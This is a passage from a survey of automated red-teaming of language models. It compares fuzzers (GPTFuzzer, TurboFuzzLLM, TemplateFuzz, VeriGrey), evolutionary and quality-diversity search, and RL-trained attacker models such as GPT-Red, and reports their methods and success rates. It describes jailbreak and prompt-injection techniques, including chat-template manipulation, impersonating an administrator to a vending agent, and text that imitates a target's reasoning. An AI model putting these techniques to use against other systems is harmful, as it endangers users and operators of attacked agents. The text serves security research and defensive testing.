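so the search picks the delivery note, despite its worse record. If the delivery note goes on averaging 0.2, its bonus shrinks with every turn, and the shelf label has the higher score again after four more rounds.

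This rule can still get stuck on one early success and its descendants. Yu and colleagues therefore arranged the templates in a tree. The original seeds are children of a single root, and each successful mutant is a child of the template it came from. To pick a seed, the search starts at the root, moves to the child with the highest score, and repeats this step until it reaches a template with no children.

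An ordinary tree search of this kind has two faults, and they corrected both. A template that has had one successful mutant would never get another turn, because the search always passes through it to its children. They gave the search a fixed probability of stopping at each step and using the template it has reached. The search could also still spend most of its turns on one long line of descent, so they made successes deep in the tree count for less:

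$$\text{credited reward} = \max(\text{reward} - \alpha \times \text{path length},\ \beta)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a full reward of 1 falls to 0.7 after a path of three templates and to 0.2, the minimum set by $\beta$, after a path of nine. Every template on the path receives the reduced reward.

Yu and colleagues compared the selection rules on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The best single template worked for 37% of questions with random selection, 29% when seeds took turns, 55% with the score alone and 60% with the tree. Most of the improvement therefore came from the score. It originated outside security, in the mathematics of bandit problems, which ML-trained practitioners also learn. Fuzzing researchers were already using it before fuzzing was applied to chatbots.

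### What GPTFuzzer achieved in 2023

Llama-2 was the hardest of the three main targets. Without mutation, the best of the 77 templates worked for 20 of 100 questions. Forty-seven templates worked for none, and 46 questions failed with every template.

GPTFuzzer could then make up to 500 calls for each of those 46 questions. Starting from all 77 seeds, it succeeded on 43 and used 178 calls on average. Starting from the five best seeds, it succeeded on all 46 with an average of about 22 calls. Starting from only the 47 templates that had never worked, it still succeeded on 21 questions, with an average of 359 calls, so a template that fails can evidently be a few changes away from one that works.

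Good seeds thus cut the number of calls the search needed to about an eighth, as a fuzzing specialist would expect. But Yu and colleagues identified the five best seeds by first trying every template on every question, which took 7,700 calls. An attacker who had to make those calls too would save much less.

In another test, the tool searched for templates that each worked on many of the 100 questions, with 50,000 calls in total. The best single template worked on 60% of the questions. The advertised figure of over 90% on Llama-2 is the share of questions on which at least one of the five best templates worked, and some choices of starting seeds gave a lower share.

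For the transfer tests, GPTFuzzer attacked ChatGPT, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B together, using 80,000 calls in total, and kept only templates that had worked at least once on all three. Yu and colleagues then tried the five best on new questions and on models the search had never attacked. At least one of the five worked for about 90% of questions on Claude 2, about 95% on PaLM 2, and over 60% on Bard and GPT-4.

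All of these models have long had successors, and the seeds are dated too. On the commercial models of 2023, the hand-written templates ranked second, behind GPTFuzzer's and ahead of GCG. Much of the tool's strength therefore came from what internet users had already written. By 2026, well-known role-play templates achieved almost nothing against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in Franco's campaign. Yu and colleagues had also noted that mutants tend to share the structure of their seeds, which makes it hard to find new kinds of attack this way.

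### TurboFuzzLLM and TemplateFuzz

Goel, Wu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) report in *TURBOFUZZLLM* that GPTFuzzer wasted calls when they tried to use it in practice. GPTFuzzer tries each new template on every question, so with 200 questions and a limit of 4,000 calls, it could test only about 20 templates.

This version drops a template if it fails on the first tenth of the questions. It also adds five mutations, one of which shows the rewriting model how an earlier template improved and has it make the same kind of change to another. Reinforcement learning picks the template and the mutation for each round. Like GPTFuzzer, the tool needs only black-box access.

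Against GPT-4o, TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 98% of the questions and needed 20 calls per success, while GPTFuzzer succeeded on 28% and needed 73. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 100% and GPTFuzzer on 58%. The target models date from 2023 and 2024.

Goel and colleagues then removed the improvements to see which mattered. Success against GPT-4o fell from 98% to 31% without the rule for giving up early, to 54% without the new mutations, and to 76% without the learned selection. This is good evidence for the security view, or at least for the value of practical testing experience, because the most valuable change was a few lines of code that anyone with fuzzing experience might have written. The reinforcement learning used for selection mattered least.

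*TemplateFuzz* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) alters the chat template, the fixed format that software wraps around a conversation before a model reads it, and leaves the harmful question as it is. It changes five elements: the standing instructions, earlier messages, labels for who is speaking, markers between messages and the cue for the model to start its reply. Security testers will find the idea familiar, since many old software bugs come from programs that misread where one field ends and the next begins.

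The attacker must be able to change the chat template, which anyone running an open model on their own computer can do. This requires more than strict black-box access. Shen and colleagues could not change the chat templates of the commercial models, so they imitated altered templates inside ordinary messages, which is a form of prompt injection and needs only text access.

Altering the format can make a model produce gibberish, which would make the jailbreak useless, so the search also tests each altered template on ordinary exam questions and favours those that leave the model's answers intact. Across twelve open models, at least one of the five best templates worked for 98.2% of harmful questions on average, and accuracy on the exam questions fell by 1.1%. The imitation method averaged a 90% success rate on five commercial models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

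The same experiments cast some doubt on TurboFuzzLLM's lead. On the twelve open models, its five best templates covered about 84% of questions, while GPTFuzzer's covered 89%. This comparison allowed each tool 100 new templates and any number of calls. Giving up early saves calls but not templates, so this probably removed TurboFuzzLLM's main advantage. With a limit of 100 calls per question on Llama-2-7B-Chat, TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 33 of 50 questions, GPTFuzzer on 15 and TemplateFuzz on 47. The best fuzzer therefore depends on whether the attacker needs to limit templates or calls.

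### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates and gives each a fitness, a number that measures how well it does. It picks the fitter candidates as parents, combines them (crossover), makes small random changes (mutation), and repeats the process with the offspring. GPTFuzzer already does most of this, and the line between fuzzing and evolutionary search is blurred.

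A candidate can also be a set of strategies instead of a text. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) represents each candidate as a row of ones and zeros that shows which strategies from a library an attack should use. With five strategies, 10100 means "use the first and the third". Crossing 10100 with 01001 after the second digit gives 10001, and a mutation might turn that into 10011. A language model would then write the attack, so the search only has to explore the $2^N$ combinations of $N$ strategies.

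The access a genetic attack needs depends on its fitness measure. If fitness is a judge's score for the reply, text access is enough. Nasr and colleagues ran an evolutionary search of this sort, with scores from their critic model. AutoDAN, a well-known genetic attack from 2023, instead ranks candidates by how probable they make a reply that opens by agreeing. GCG optimises the same quantity, which an attacker who sees only finished text cannot compute. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) therefore class AutoDAN as a white-box attack in *Rainbow Teaming*.

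Evolutionary search also tends to converge on one kind of attack, because once that kind works, its descendants crowd out the rest. The question-writing model that Perez and colleagues trained similarly settled on a single kind of question. A company that wants to repair its model needs to find many different failures, so many versions of the same one help little.

*Rainbow Teaming* deals with this through a quality-diversity search, which looks for the best candidate of each kind. The search keeps its archive as a grid, which in the main experiments had ten risk categories on one side and ten attack styles on the other. Each of the 100 cells held one prompt.

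A small grid for the grocer might have rows for pineapple and mango and columns for recipes and crosswords. In each round, the program picks an existing prompt, such as one for a mango recipe, and a cell to fill, such as pineapple crosswords. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell, changing first the fruit and then the style. If the new prompt is too similar to its parent, the program drops it. Otherwise, the target replies to it, and a judge compares that reply with the reply to the cell's current prompt. The program keeps in the cell whichever prompt led to the worse reply for the grocer.

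The program chooses weak cells more often, so it spends less effort where it already has a good attack. Samvelyan and colleagues got worse results when they allowed mutations only within a cell or started every prompt from scratch. An attack on one subject apparently often needs only small changes to work on another.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew unsafe replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 98% did so from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These are shares of the stored prompts, each aimed at any unsafe reply in a broad category, so they can't be compared with success rates on a fixed list of goals. The method needs only black-box access, but the models it attacked are no longer current. *RainbowPlus* (2025) criticises the original for storing only one prompt per cell, which discards every other attack of the same kind.

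Evolutionary search has a weaker claim to be a security technique than fuzzing does. *Rainbow Teaming* comes from AI researchers at Meta and two universities, and its grid method, MAP-Elites, comes from evolutionary computation. Someone trained in security would understand the MAP-Elites archive quickly, but so would anyone with experience in optimisation.

### A refusal tells the search very little

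The comparison with software fuzzing is weakest when it comes to detecting a successful attack. The operating system reports when a program crashes, but a judge must decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. Yu and colleagues distinguish full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. A reply that plays along with a role but withholds the harmful content is easy to confuse with one that supplies the content and adds a warning. When people judged 100 of the replies from *Rainbow Teaming*, they agreed with each other only 83% of the time.

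AFL can make progress even when no input causes a crash, because its branch record shows which inputs reached new code. GPTFuzzer takes most of its design from AFL but has no such record, so it keeps a template only if the template has already succeeded.

That hardly mattered against ChatGPT in 2023, because the seeds already worked. It matters much more against a model that refuses nearly everything, since near misses and hopeless attempts get the same refusal. Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeuronFuzz* that making more calls does not solve this, because each call yields equally little information.

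Counting branches would not help, because a language model runs the same code on every prompt, with different numbers. A single greeting could give almost complete branch coverage. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents. An agent can run the same code whether it reads a file or overwrites it, because the difference lies in which tool the model chose.

Their solution, VeriGrey, records the sequence of tools that the agent uses. If an injected text makes the agent use a new tool, or familiar tools in a new order, VeriGrey keeps the text as a seed even if the attack failed. It makes more mutations of seeds that lead to more kinds of new behavior. This method closely follows AFL, and Zhang and colleagues measured what it adds.

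VeriGrey was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated email, travel, banking and messaging while an attacker plants text in what it reads. With GPT-4.1 as the model and at most 100 runs of the agent for each user task, VeriGrey achieved 70.7% of the attacker's goals, compared with 37.7% for a black-box fuzzer. Without the record of tools, its success rate fell to 59.6%. On the hardest goals, it fell from 43.3% to 21.6%, probably because these take several steps and the record shows when an attack has partly succeeded.

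However, VeriGrey's rate fell more, to 44.0%, when its mutations no longer tied the attacker's goal to the user's task. A plausible story therefore raised the rate more than coverage feedback did, and neither fuzzing experience nor a machine-learning degree teaches people how to write such a story.

VeriGrey also needs more than text access, because the tester has to add logging to the agent. NeuronFuzz reads activations inside the model, so it can rank two refused prompts without generating a reply. TriageFuzz, the method in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026), gets its refusal signals from a second model and sends the target only ordinary messages. The table compares what each method needs.

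| Method | What guides the search | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer, TurboFuzzLLM | A judge's verdicts on replies | Black-box |
| Rainbow Teaming | A judge's comparison of two replies | Black-box |
| TriageFuzz | Refusal signals from a second model | Black-box |
| TemplateFuzz | Verdicts on replies, plus exam accuracy | Control of the chat template, or black-box for the imitation method |
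| VeriGrey | The sequence of tools the agent uses | An agent with added logging |
| AutoDAN | The probability of an agreeing opening | Output probabilities |
| NeuronFuzz | Activations inside the model | White-box |

Most methods for distinguishing one refusal from another require things that a company testing its own product has but an outsider attacking a commercial chatbot lacks. Software fuzzing techniques therefore carry over to language models best when defenders use them.

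### Whether a taxonomy could measure coverage

Testers can also use branch coverage to see how much of a program remains untested. Red teams have no agreed way to measure this for prompts. They can report how many prompts they sent, but ten thousand rewordings of one trick may test less than ten different tricks.

One candidate is PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injections that Damianakis and Psounis present in *SoK* (October 2026). It sorts attacks by how the attacker builds the text, regardless of the attack's goal or where the text appears. Its six classes cover changes to the instruction, its apparent source, its legibility, the reasons given for obeying it, the situation the model is supposed to be in, and the form of the reply. The classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 finer variants.

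The taxonomy reveals gaps in test coverage that a success rate does not show. The agent benchmarks commonly used to evaluate defences, including AgentDojo, contain only two to four of the six classes. In a public competition where people attacked a defended email assistant, 69% of sampled entries used disguised wording, compared with 5% of the benchmark texts. A defence could do well on such benchmarks while barely being tested against what attackers actually try.

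Damianakis and Psounis suggested that red teams count the classes they have tried, but in October they had not tested the idea. They tested it in November in *AutoPI* (2026), which describes an attacker model that writes an injection for every variant in the taxonomy and then revises the injections that fail. They define coverage as the share of classes, techniques or variants with at least one success. The tool is black-box and needs no training.

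On AgentDojo, against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI succeeded with over 90% of the techniques, and no rival attacker exceeded 65%. Some of this gap is unsurprising, because AutoPI works through a list of techniques and the measure counts successes on that list. On the usual measure, the number of scenarios broken, a trained attacker called CtH did better than AutoPI at equal cost. AutoPI broke the most scenarios when it refined one strong known injection, but it then covered fewer techniques.

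A search that succeeds more often can still find fewer distinct vulnerabilities. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment with another tool, ASPIRE, in which a search that only refined what had worked succeeded more often than one that only explored (45.5% against 40.0%) but found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81). They also cite Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general adaptive attack in 60% of scenarios but one restricted to a single technique in only 36%. The general search had evidently not made full use of that technique.

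PIAtlas could therefore serve as a useful checklist for prompt injection. It does not cover jailbreaks of a model that has no other instructions to override. It also differs from branch coverage because its labels describe the text that the attacker wrote, whereas AFL records what the target did with its input. Coverage in AutoPI rises only when an attack succeeds, so it cannot show which of two failed attacks was more promising.

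The field hasn't settled on this map either. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks sort attacks into a grid of four targets and six kinds of defence that an attack can bypass. The three main benchmarks they examined fill at most six of the 24 cells. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) measures coverage by the categories of a content policy, and *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) by six categories of threat. A red team could therefore report full coverage on one of these measures and very little on another.

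The maps also draw on different expertise. Iyer and colleagues built theirs on STRIDE, a scheme security teams have long used to list threats to ordinary software. Damianakis and Psounis derived theirs from how a language model reads, ranks and responds to instructions, which is closer to what people trained in machine learning know.

Any such map can credit an input only for using techniques that someone has already listed, whereas AFL's branch coverage can credit one for reaching code that its operator had never thought about. Damianakis and Psounis checked their six-class taxonomy against 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that required a seventh class. This suggests that the taxonomy covers the attacks people already know, but it cannot rule out a kind of attack that nobody has yet described.

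## The view that machine-learning specialists gain the advantage: trained attacker models

PAIR, Tree of Attacks and the fuzzers never change the attacker model's weights, so the model doesn't get better at attacking with use. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, which makes the improvement last. On this view, models trained this way are now the strongest black-box attackers, and the advantage goes to the few people with the skill and computing power to train them.

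Two projects from 2026 support this view. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested trained attackers against GPT-5.6-Terra, a recent OpenAI model. Attackers trained with either of two existing methods failed on every attempt. When Yin and colleagues used one of those methods to train an attacker on easier targets first, it succeeded in 45% of test cases. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attacker model of the same name, whose training took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's commercial models.

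### How reward trains an attacker

Suppose the attacker model writes eight requests to make the grocer's chatbot say "pineapple". The judge gives a reward of 1 to each request that works and 0 to the rest. Two work, so the average reward is 0.25. A common training method compares each request's reward with the group's average, which puts the successes 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. The training program then adjusts the attacker model's weights to make the successes slightly more probable and the failures slightly less. It repeats this many times for many goals.

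The person running the training needs the attacker model's weights but only text access to the target. Once trained, the attacker model can write a good request for "mango" on the first try, whereas PAIR would have to start a new search.

If all eight requests fail, none differs from the average and the attacker learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. When each request has a probability $s$ of working, the chance that a group of $K$ requests contains both a success and a failure is

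$$1 - (1-s)^K - s^K.$$

The attacker learns only from groups of requests that include at least one success. With groups of eight, a 10% chance of success per request makes 57% of groups useful, while a 0.1% chance makes fewer than 1% useful.

Yin and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. Their attacker began as a small open model, Qwen3-4B, which had no success against GPT-5.6-Terra or GPT-5.6-Luna. They solved the problem with a curriculum, training the attacker on targets that were progressively harder to break. They used AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 cases in which an attacker plants text in what an AI agent reads. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of ten injections worked.

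| Targets used in training, in order | Tested against | Success within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Luna only | Luna | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 87.5% |
| Terra only | Terra | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 45.0% |

Starting with an easy target was not enough, because an attacker that had learned to beat GPT-4o-mini still almost never beat Luna. Each target has to be one that the attacker can already beat occasionally, so before each stage Yin and colleagues froze the attacker and checked that it had at least some success against the next target.

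This is good evidence for the view. An attacker model that fails on every attempt may never have received a reward, but suspecting this takes some understanding of reinforcement learning. Someone without that understanding might reasonably conclude that the target was secure.

### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Rewarding an attacker model only for success does not favor new kinds of attack. The first attacks that work receive most of the rewards and displace the others, as in evolutionary search and in the question-writing model that Perez and colleagues trained.

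In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to reward variety as well. They trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo.

They first had a language model write thousands of different goals, each with a yes-or-no question for the judge. If the goal was to make the target recommend daily exercise, for example, the question would be whether the reply recommends it. The attacker also received a simple sample attack for each goal and got a higher reward if its first attack stayed close to the sample. Because the samples varied, this reward encouraged the attacker to vary its attacks.

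This still left many attacks with different subjects and the same form. A story about a pineapple at a fruit market and a story about a mango at a fruit market have different goals but use one trick. Beutel and colleagues therefore had the attacker make five attempts in a row at each goal and rewarded each later attempt for differing in style from the earlier ones:

$$R_{\text{diversity}} = 1 - \max_{t < T}\ \text{similarity}(\text{style of attack } t,\ \text{style of attack } T)$$

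To measure style, they turned each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and removed the part that reflected the attack's goal. The two fruit-market stories would then have nearly identical embeddings, while a crossword clue would have a different one.

The attacker's total reward was the product of its rewards for success, closeness to the sample, variety and brevity, so it could not offset a low score on one with a high score on another. Brevity was included because the attacker could otherwise raise its variety score by adding random text.

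The table shows their results for jailbreaks. A diversity of 0 means that all the attacks were alike.

| Method | Diversity | Diversity of style | Success by attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Generated goals and sample attacks | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| The same, plus a reward for varied attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, plus a reward for varied style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

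The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower, but its attacks were nearly ten times as varied in style. Success here meant any reply that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as unsafe. When Beutel and colleagues counted only replies that met the particular goal, success fell to 15% without the variety reward and 3% with it. The attacker models had mostly learned to trigger the moderation tool without asking for what the goal specified.

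The method worked better for prompt injection, where the judge's question about the goal was the only measure of success. Training raised the success rate from 2% to between 32% and 42%, and the attacks were about as varied as the untrained model's.

Results also differed a lot between training runs with the same settings. One rival method, which rewarded the attacker for avoiding its own earlier attacks, averaged 69% success with a standard deviation of 42 points. Beutel and colleagues also found that their own method was sensitive to small changes in the rewards. A beginner can copy PAIR's settings from its paper, but a beginner whose training run collapsed would probably have little idea which reward to change.

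### Goals that the attacker has not seen

An attacker model that has to be retrained for every new goal is of limited use to a red team. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), working at NVIDIA, tried to train an attacker that would work on any goal its operator could describe in English. They started from Qwen3-8B, an open model that had been through safety training.

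For each goal, a much larger model wrote specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and five yes-or-no questions for the judge. The attacker trained on goals such as making the target produce insults, profanity and threats. The researchers then tested it on different goals, mostly involving code, such as making the target import software packages that do not exist. This is a security risk because a criminal can publish a malicious package under the invented name.

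The attacker's success rate per attempt rose from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained on, and from 21% to 29% on unseen goals. Another version reached 38% on the unseen goals, but it had done less well in the tests the researchers used to choose their best model, so an operator would have had no reason to pick it in advance.

The attacker therefore learned something general, though most of its improvement was specific to the goals it had practised. The true gain on unseen goals may be larger than these figures, because every model scored zero on some of those goals when the description given to the attacker did not match what the automatic check tested for. Longer training also made the attacker worse on some unseen goals while it was still improving on the familiar ones.

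Padmakumar and colleagues also tried rewarding variety. This made the attacks more varied and more successful on unseen goals under one combination of settings, but training collapsed under the settings that had otherwise worked best, and they could not explain why.

The best model took about two days to train on two machines with eight H100 data-centre GPUs each. A university department or a small company could rent that hardware. Even at NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs, compute was limited enough that every result comes from a single run.

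### How GPT-Red works

OpenAI introduced GPT-Red in July 2026. The company had already used reinforcement learning for automated red teaming, including on the browser agent discussed in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and is far larger than the other attackers described here.

GPT-Red trained mostly on prompt injection. Suppose the grocer's chatbot now reads email, and a customer-service worker asks it to summarise a message from a supplier. GPT-Red has to get the word "pineapple" into the summary. It can rewrite the supplier's message, but it can't change the grocer's instructions or the chatbot's other tools. In general, it may change one tool result or a few unimportant files, and it usually sees the user's latest request and the original text it will replace. Automatic checks reject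 any attack that breaks these limits.

GPT-Red can test its drafts before it commits to one. It writes a draft to a file and passes it to a tool called defender_model, which runs the target on it. The tool returns what the target did, comments from judge models and sometimes the likelihoods of the target's tokens. GPT-Red can then edit the draft or write a program that generates variants. In one exercise it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possible numbers.

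In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that this kind of revision helps even without training. An attacker model that could build on its earlier attempts succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts, and the gap widened as the query budget grew.

The targets learn during training as well, so the paper calls them defenders. This arrangement, in which opponents improve by playing against each other, is known as self-play. One round goes as follows:

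1. The program picks a task, such as summarising the supplier's email, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It chooses the text that GPT-Red may change and sets a goal.
3. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits one attack. The program throws away the practice runs.
4. If the attack breaks the rules, GPT-Red's reward is zero.
5. Otherwise the program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
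6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the summary.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Self-play also acts as a curriculum because the defenders are easy to beat early on. This makes GPT-Red less likely to face the cold start that stopped the smaller attackers. In smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate dropped whenever the defender learned to resist its current trick and recovered once the attacker found another.

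When Wallace and colleagues used a single defender, the attacker often settled on a few tricks, much as Beutel's attackers had. Using many defenders with different weaknesses reduced this. When an early version of the attacker had trained against nine defenders, the attacks it wrote for one did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that it was adapting to each. Training the attacker against defenders that did not learn made it better at beating them but worse at beating others.

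The paper puts the total computing power at roughly what OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models and calls this the largest documented safety training run. Probably only a handful of companies could afford to repeat it.

### Comparisons with people and with GPT-5.5

News coverage of GPT-Red centred on how it compared with human red-teamers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reported that GPT-Red's attacks succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, against 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), gives the same figures. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios came from a public prompt-injection competition held in 2025.

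The human figure of 13% may be the success rate of the average human attack, whereas GPT-Red's 84% comes from attacks that it had already tested and revised. The paper on GPT-Red describes the comparison as one of average attack success rates. The 13% is unlikely to be the share of scenarios that people managed to break. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, kept up to nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario. They kept 109 for GPT-5.1, which must come from at least 13 of the main competition's 37 scenarios, so people broke GPT-5.1 in at least 35% of them.

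The two sides had similar access in some respects. The human entrants saw the conversation, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could try an attack and read the reply as often as they liked before submitting it. But GPT-Red had several advantages:

- It could see comments from judge models on every draft. People received a verdict only when they submitted an attack.
- Its training targets were OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5, so it had practised on close relatives of GPT-5.1 and possibly on GPT-5.1 itself. The competition hid the models' names, and GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of its two main rounds.
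- It worked on every scenario it was given. People chose their own scenarios and divided their time among 13 models.

GPT-Red would probably have won a fairer contest too, but it is hard to tell by how much. Wallace and colleagues add that the result does not show it is better than people in general, since people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it never tries.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is better evidence of what training adds, because GPT-Red is GPT-5.5 with attack training. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without testing it, it did about as well as the human entrants. It did much better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still with the same number of queries.

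Both models also attacked a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but only GPT-Red went on to break harder ones. An operator may therefore gain little from using a trained attacker against a weakly defended target.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real system, an AI agent called Vendy that runs a vending machine in its office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. The attack used fake metadata to pose as a trusted administrator. Many people could have thought of this, since impersonating an administrator is one of the oldest tricks in security, but GPT-Red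 contributed by testing many versions until one worked.

### Whether training on the attacks favours defence

OpenAI built GPT-Red to make its own models harder to attack. It trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's injections, and several previous models on injections from earlier versions of GPT-Red. In the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded, even without a commercial product's filters and other protections. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the competition except one, which the judge had wrongly counted as a success.

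The best-known attack from GPT-Red's training is text that imitates the target's own reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. GPT-5.1 resisted such attacks 5% of the time and GPT-5.6 about 96% of the time. Entrants in the 2025 competition also found and used this attack, and it had the highest success rate of any strategy that Dziemian and colleagues identified.

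A 4% success rate can still be a problem for a system that is attacked often. The Decoder puts the rate at about 3.8% and notes that a sizable number of attacks would succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3.8% chance, an attacker would have a 54% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. The successes probably cluster in a few weak scenarios, so some systems are safer than this estimate suggests and others are less safe.

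The low rate was also measured with an attacker whose injections GPT-5.6 had trained on. GPT-5.6 might do worse against an attacker that had learned separately, and Yin and colleagues tested one. Their attacker had a tiny fraction of GPT-Red's resources and could see only the targets' outputs, yet it succeeded within ten tries in 93.8% of cases against GPT-5.6-Luna and 45.0% against GPT-5.6-Terra. The single-try rates were 69.6% and 18.3%.

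These results are compatible with OpenAI's, because the company's headline results are for GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model in the family, and used different scenarios. They show that an attacker with modest means could still regularly break at least some of the GPT-5.6 models. The attacker trained on Terra also succeeded within ten tries in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, a model from the next generation, without further training.

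Defensive training raised the skill required. Both of the older training methods scored zero against Luna and Terra, and successful attacks took new research. Better defences may therefore increase the advantage of ML-trained attackers until someone publishes the next method, since the methods that anyone can download stop working first.

OpenAI argues, more optimistically, that training against a more robust model produces a stronger attacker, which then helps to train a still more robust model. The company can run this cycle before release with as many queries as it likes, while outsiders have to wait for the finished product and risk losing their accounts. This probably favours the defender when both sides have similar skill. It offers less protection after release, because the model then stays the same while attackers keep training against it.

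### Who can build a trained attacker, and who can use one

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals do not get the abilities it was trained to have. Yin and colleagues note that the details of its training recipe are not public either.

Yin and colleagues' own attacker is the nearest open equivalent, because they released its code and built it on a model that anyone can download. Repeating the work takes suitable GPUs, paid access to the targets and enough knowledge to notice when training has stalled. They give a short procedure for choosing the next target, which a competent programmer could probably follow without being able to invent it.

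Training also requires a way to tell whether each attack worked. *Learning to Inject* (2026) presents another black-box attacker, AutoInject, which must be able to detect whether the agent carried out the planted instruction. Its reward also depends on whether the agent finished the user's original task. Someone who runs a copy of the agent on their own computer can observe both, but someone who plants text in a stranger's inbox usually can't. An outsider would therefore have to build a reasonable imitation of the system first, as OpenAI did for the vending machine. Building one is closer to the reconnaissance that security-trained practitioners learn than to anything in a machine-learning course.

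Using a trained attacker is much easier than training one. GPT-Red takes a description of a system and a list of goals, and its operators can steer it with examples or general advice. NVIDIA's model takes a goal in plain English. Since the attacker trained on Terra also worked on models it had not encountered in training, one skilled person could train an attacker and give it to many people with no machine-learning background. PAIR's users already depend on other people's expertise in the same way.

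Building a trained attacker also takes security knowledge. Someone had to decide which files a realistic intruder could change and which changes would count as cheating. An early attacker that the NVIDIA team trained to obtain malware learned to ask vaguely for a script "for security purposes", because the automatic check counted any code as a success. Padmakumar and colleagues found that, even with better-trained versions, only a security expert could readily judge how dangerous some of the resulting code was. A machine-learning specialist working alone could have spent weeks raising the success rate without noticing that the attacks were harmless.

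## The view that the strength of the attacker model matters more than the operator's training

On this view, a person with no relevant training who can pay for a much better attacker model will usually reach more goals than someone with a doctorate in machine learning who runs the same copy of PAIR but can only use a small, old model.

Better general-purpose models would then reduce the value of both kinds of training. A model that can work out why an attempt failed replaces some of a security practitioner's knowledge of how to probe a system, and a model that can write and test code replaces some of an ML practitioner's knowledge of how to improve a search. Such a model doesn't have to be trained to attack. GPT-5.5, the ordinary model from which OpenAI built GPT-Red, could already write a single injection, without testing it, about as well as the human entrants in a competition.

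### More than 600 pairs of attacker and target

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, kept the attack methods the same and changed the models. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs from several model families and sizes, using four methods in which an attacker model imitates a human red-teamer. They measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering subjects from psychology to physics.

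The first version of *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) covered more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models. The February 2026 revision added pairs and replaced "laws" in the title with "trends", which suits the evidence better. More capable models were better attackers, but success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A model that easily breaks last year's chatbots may therefore do badly against this year's.

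An attacker model's success was more closely linked to its score on the social-science questions than to its score on the STEM questions. This fits the idea that jailbreaking is a kind of persuasion, and Panfilov and colleagues want developers to measure how persuasive and manipulative their models are.

However, the link is only a correlation. A model that does well on psychology questions usually does well on most other subjects too. Developers also give some models a lot of extra training in mathematics and code, which may raise STEM scores without changing how the model talks. That alone could make STEM scores a poorer guide to attacking ability than social science scores, even if knowing social science contributed nothing. To test whether it contributes, researchers would have to improve a model's social science without changing its other abilities, then check whether it became a better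 attacker.

### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues predict success from the capability gap, which compares the attacker's score with the target's. The formula uses log-odds because subtracting the raw scores would be misleading. A model that improves from 90% to 95% has halved its errors, while one that improves from 50% to 55% has removed only a tenth of them. If a model answers a share $p$ of the questions correctly, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 50% gives log-odds of 0, 80% gives 1.39 and 90% gives 2.20.

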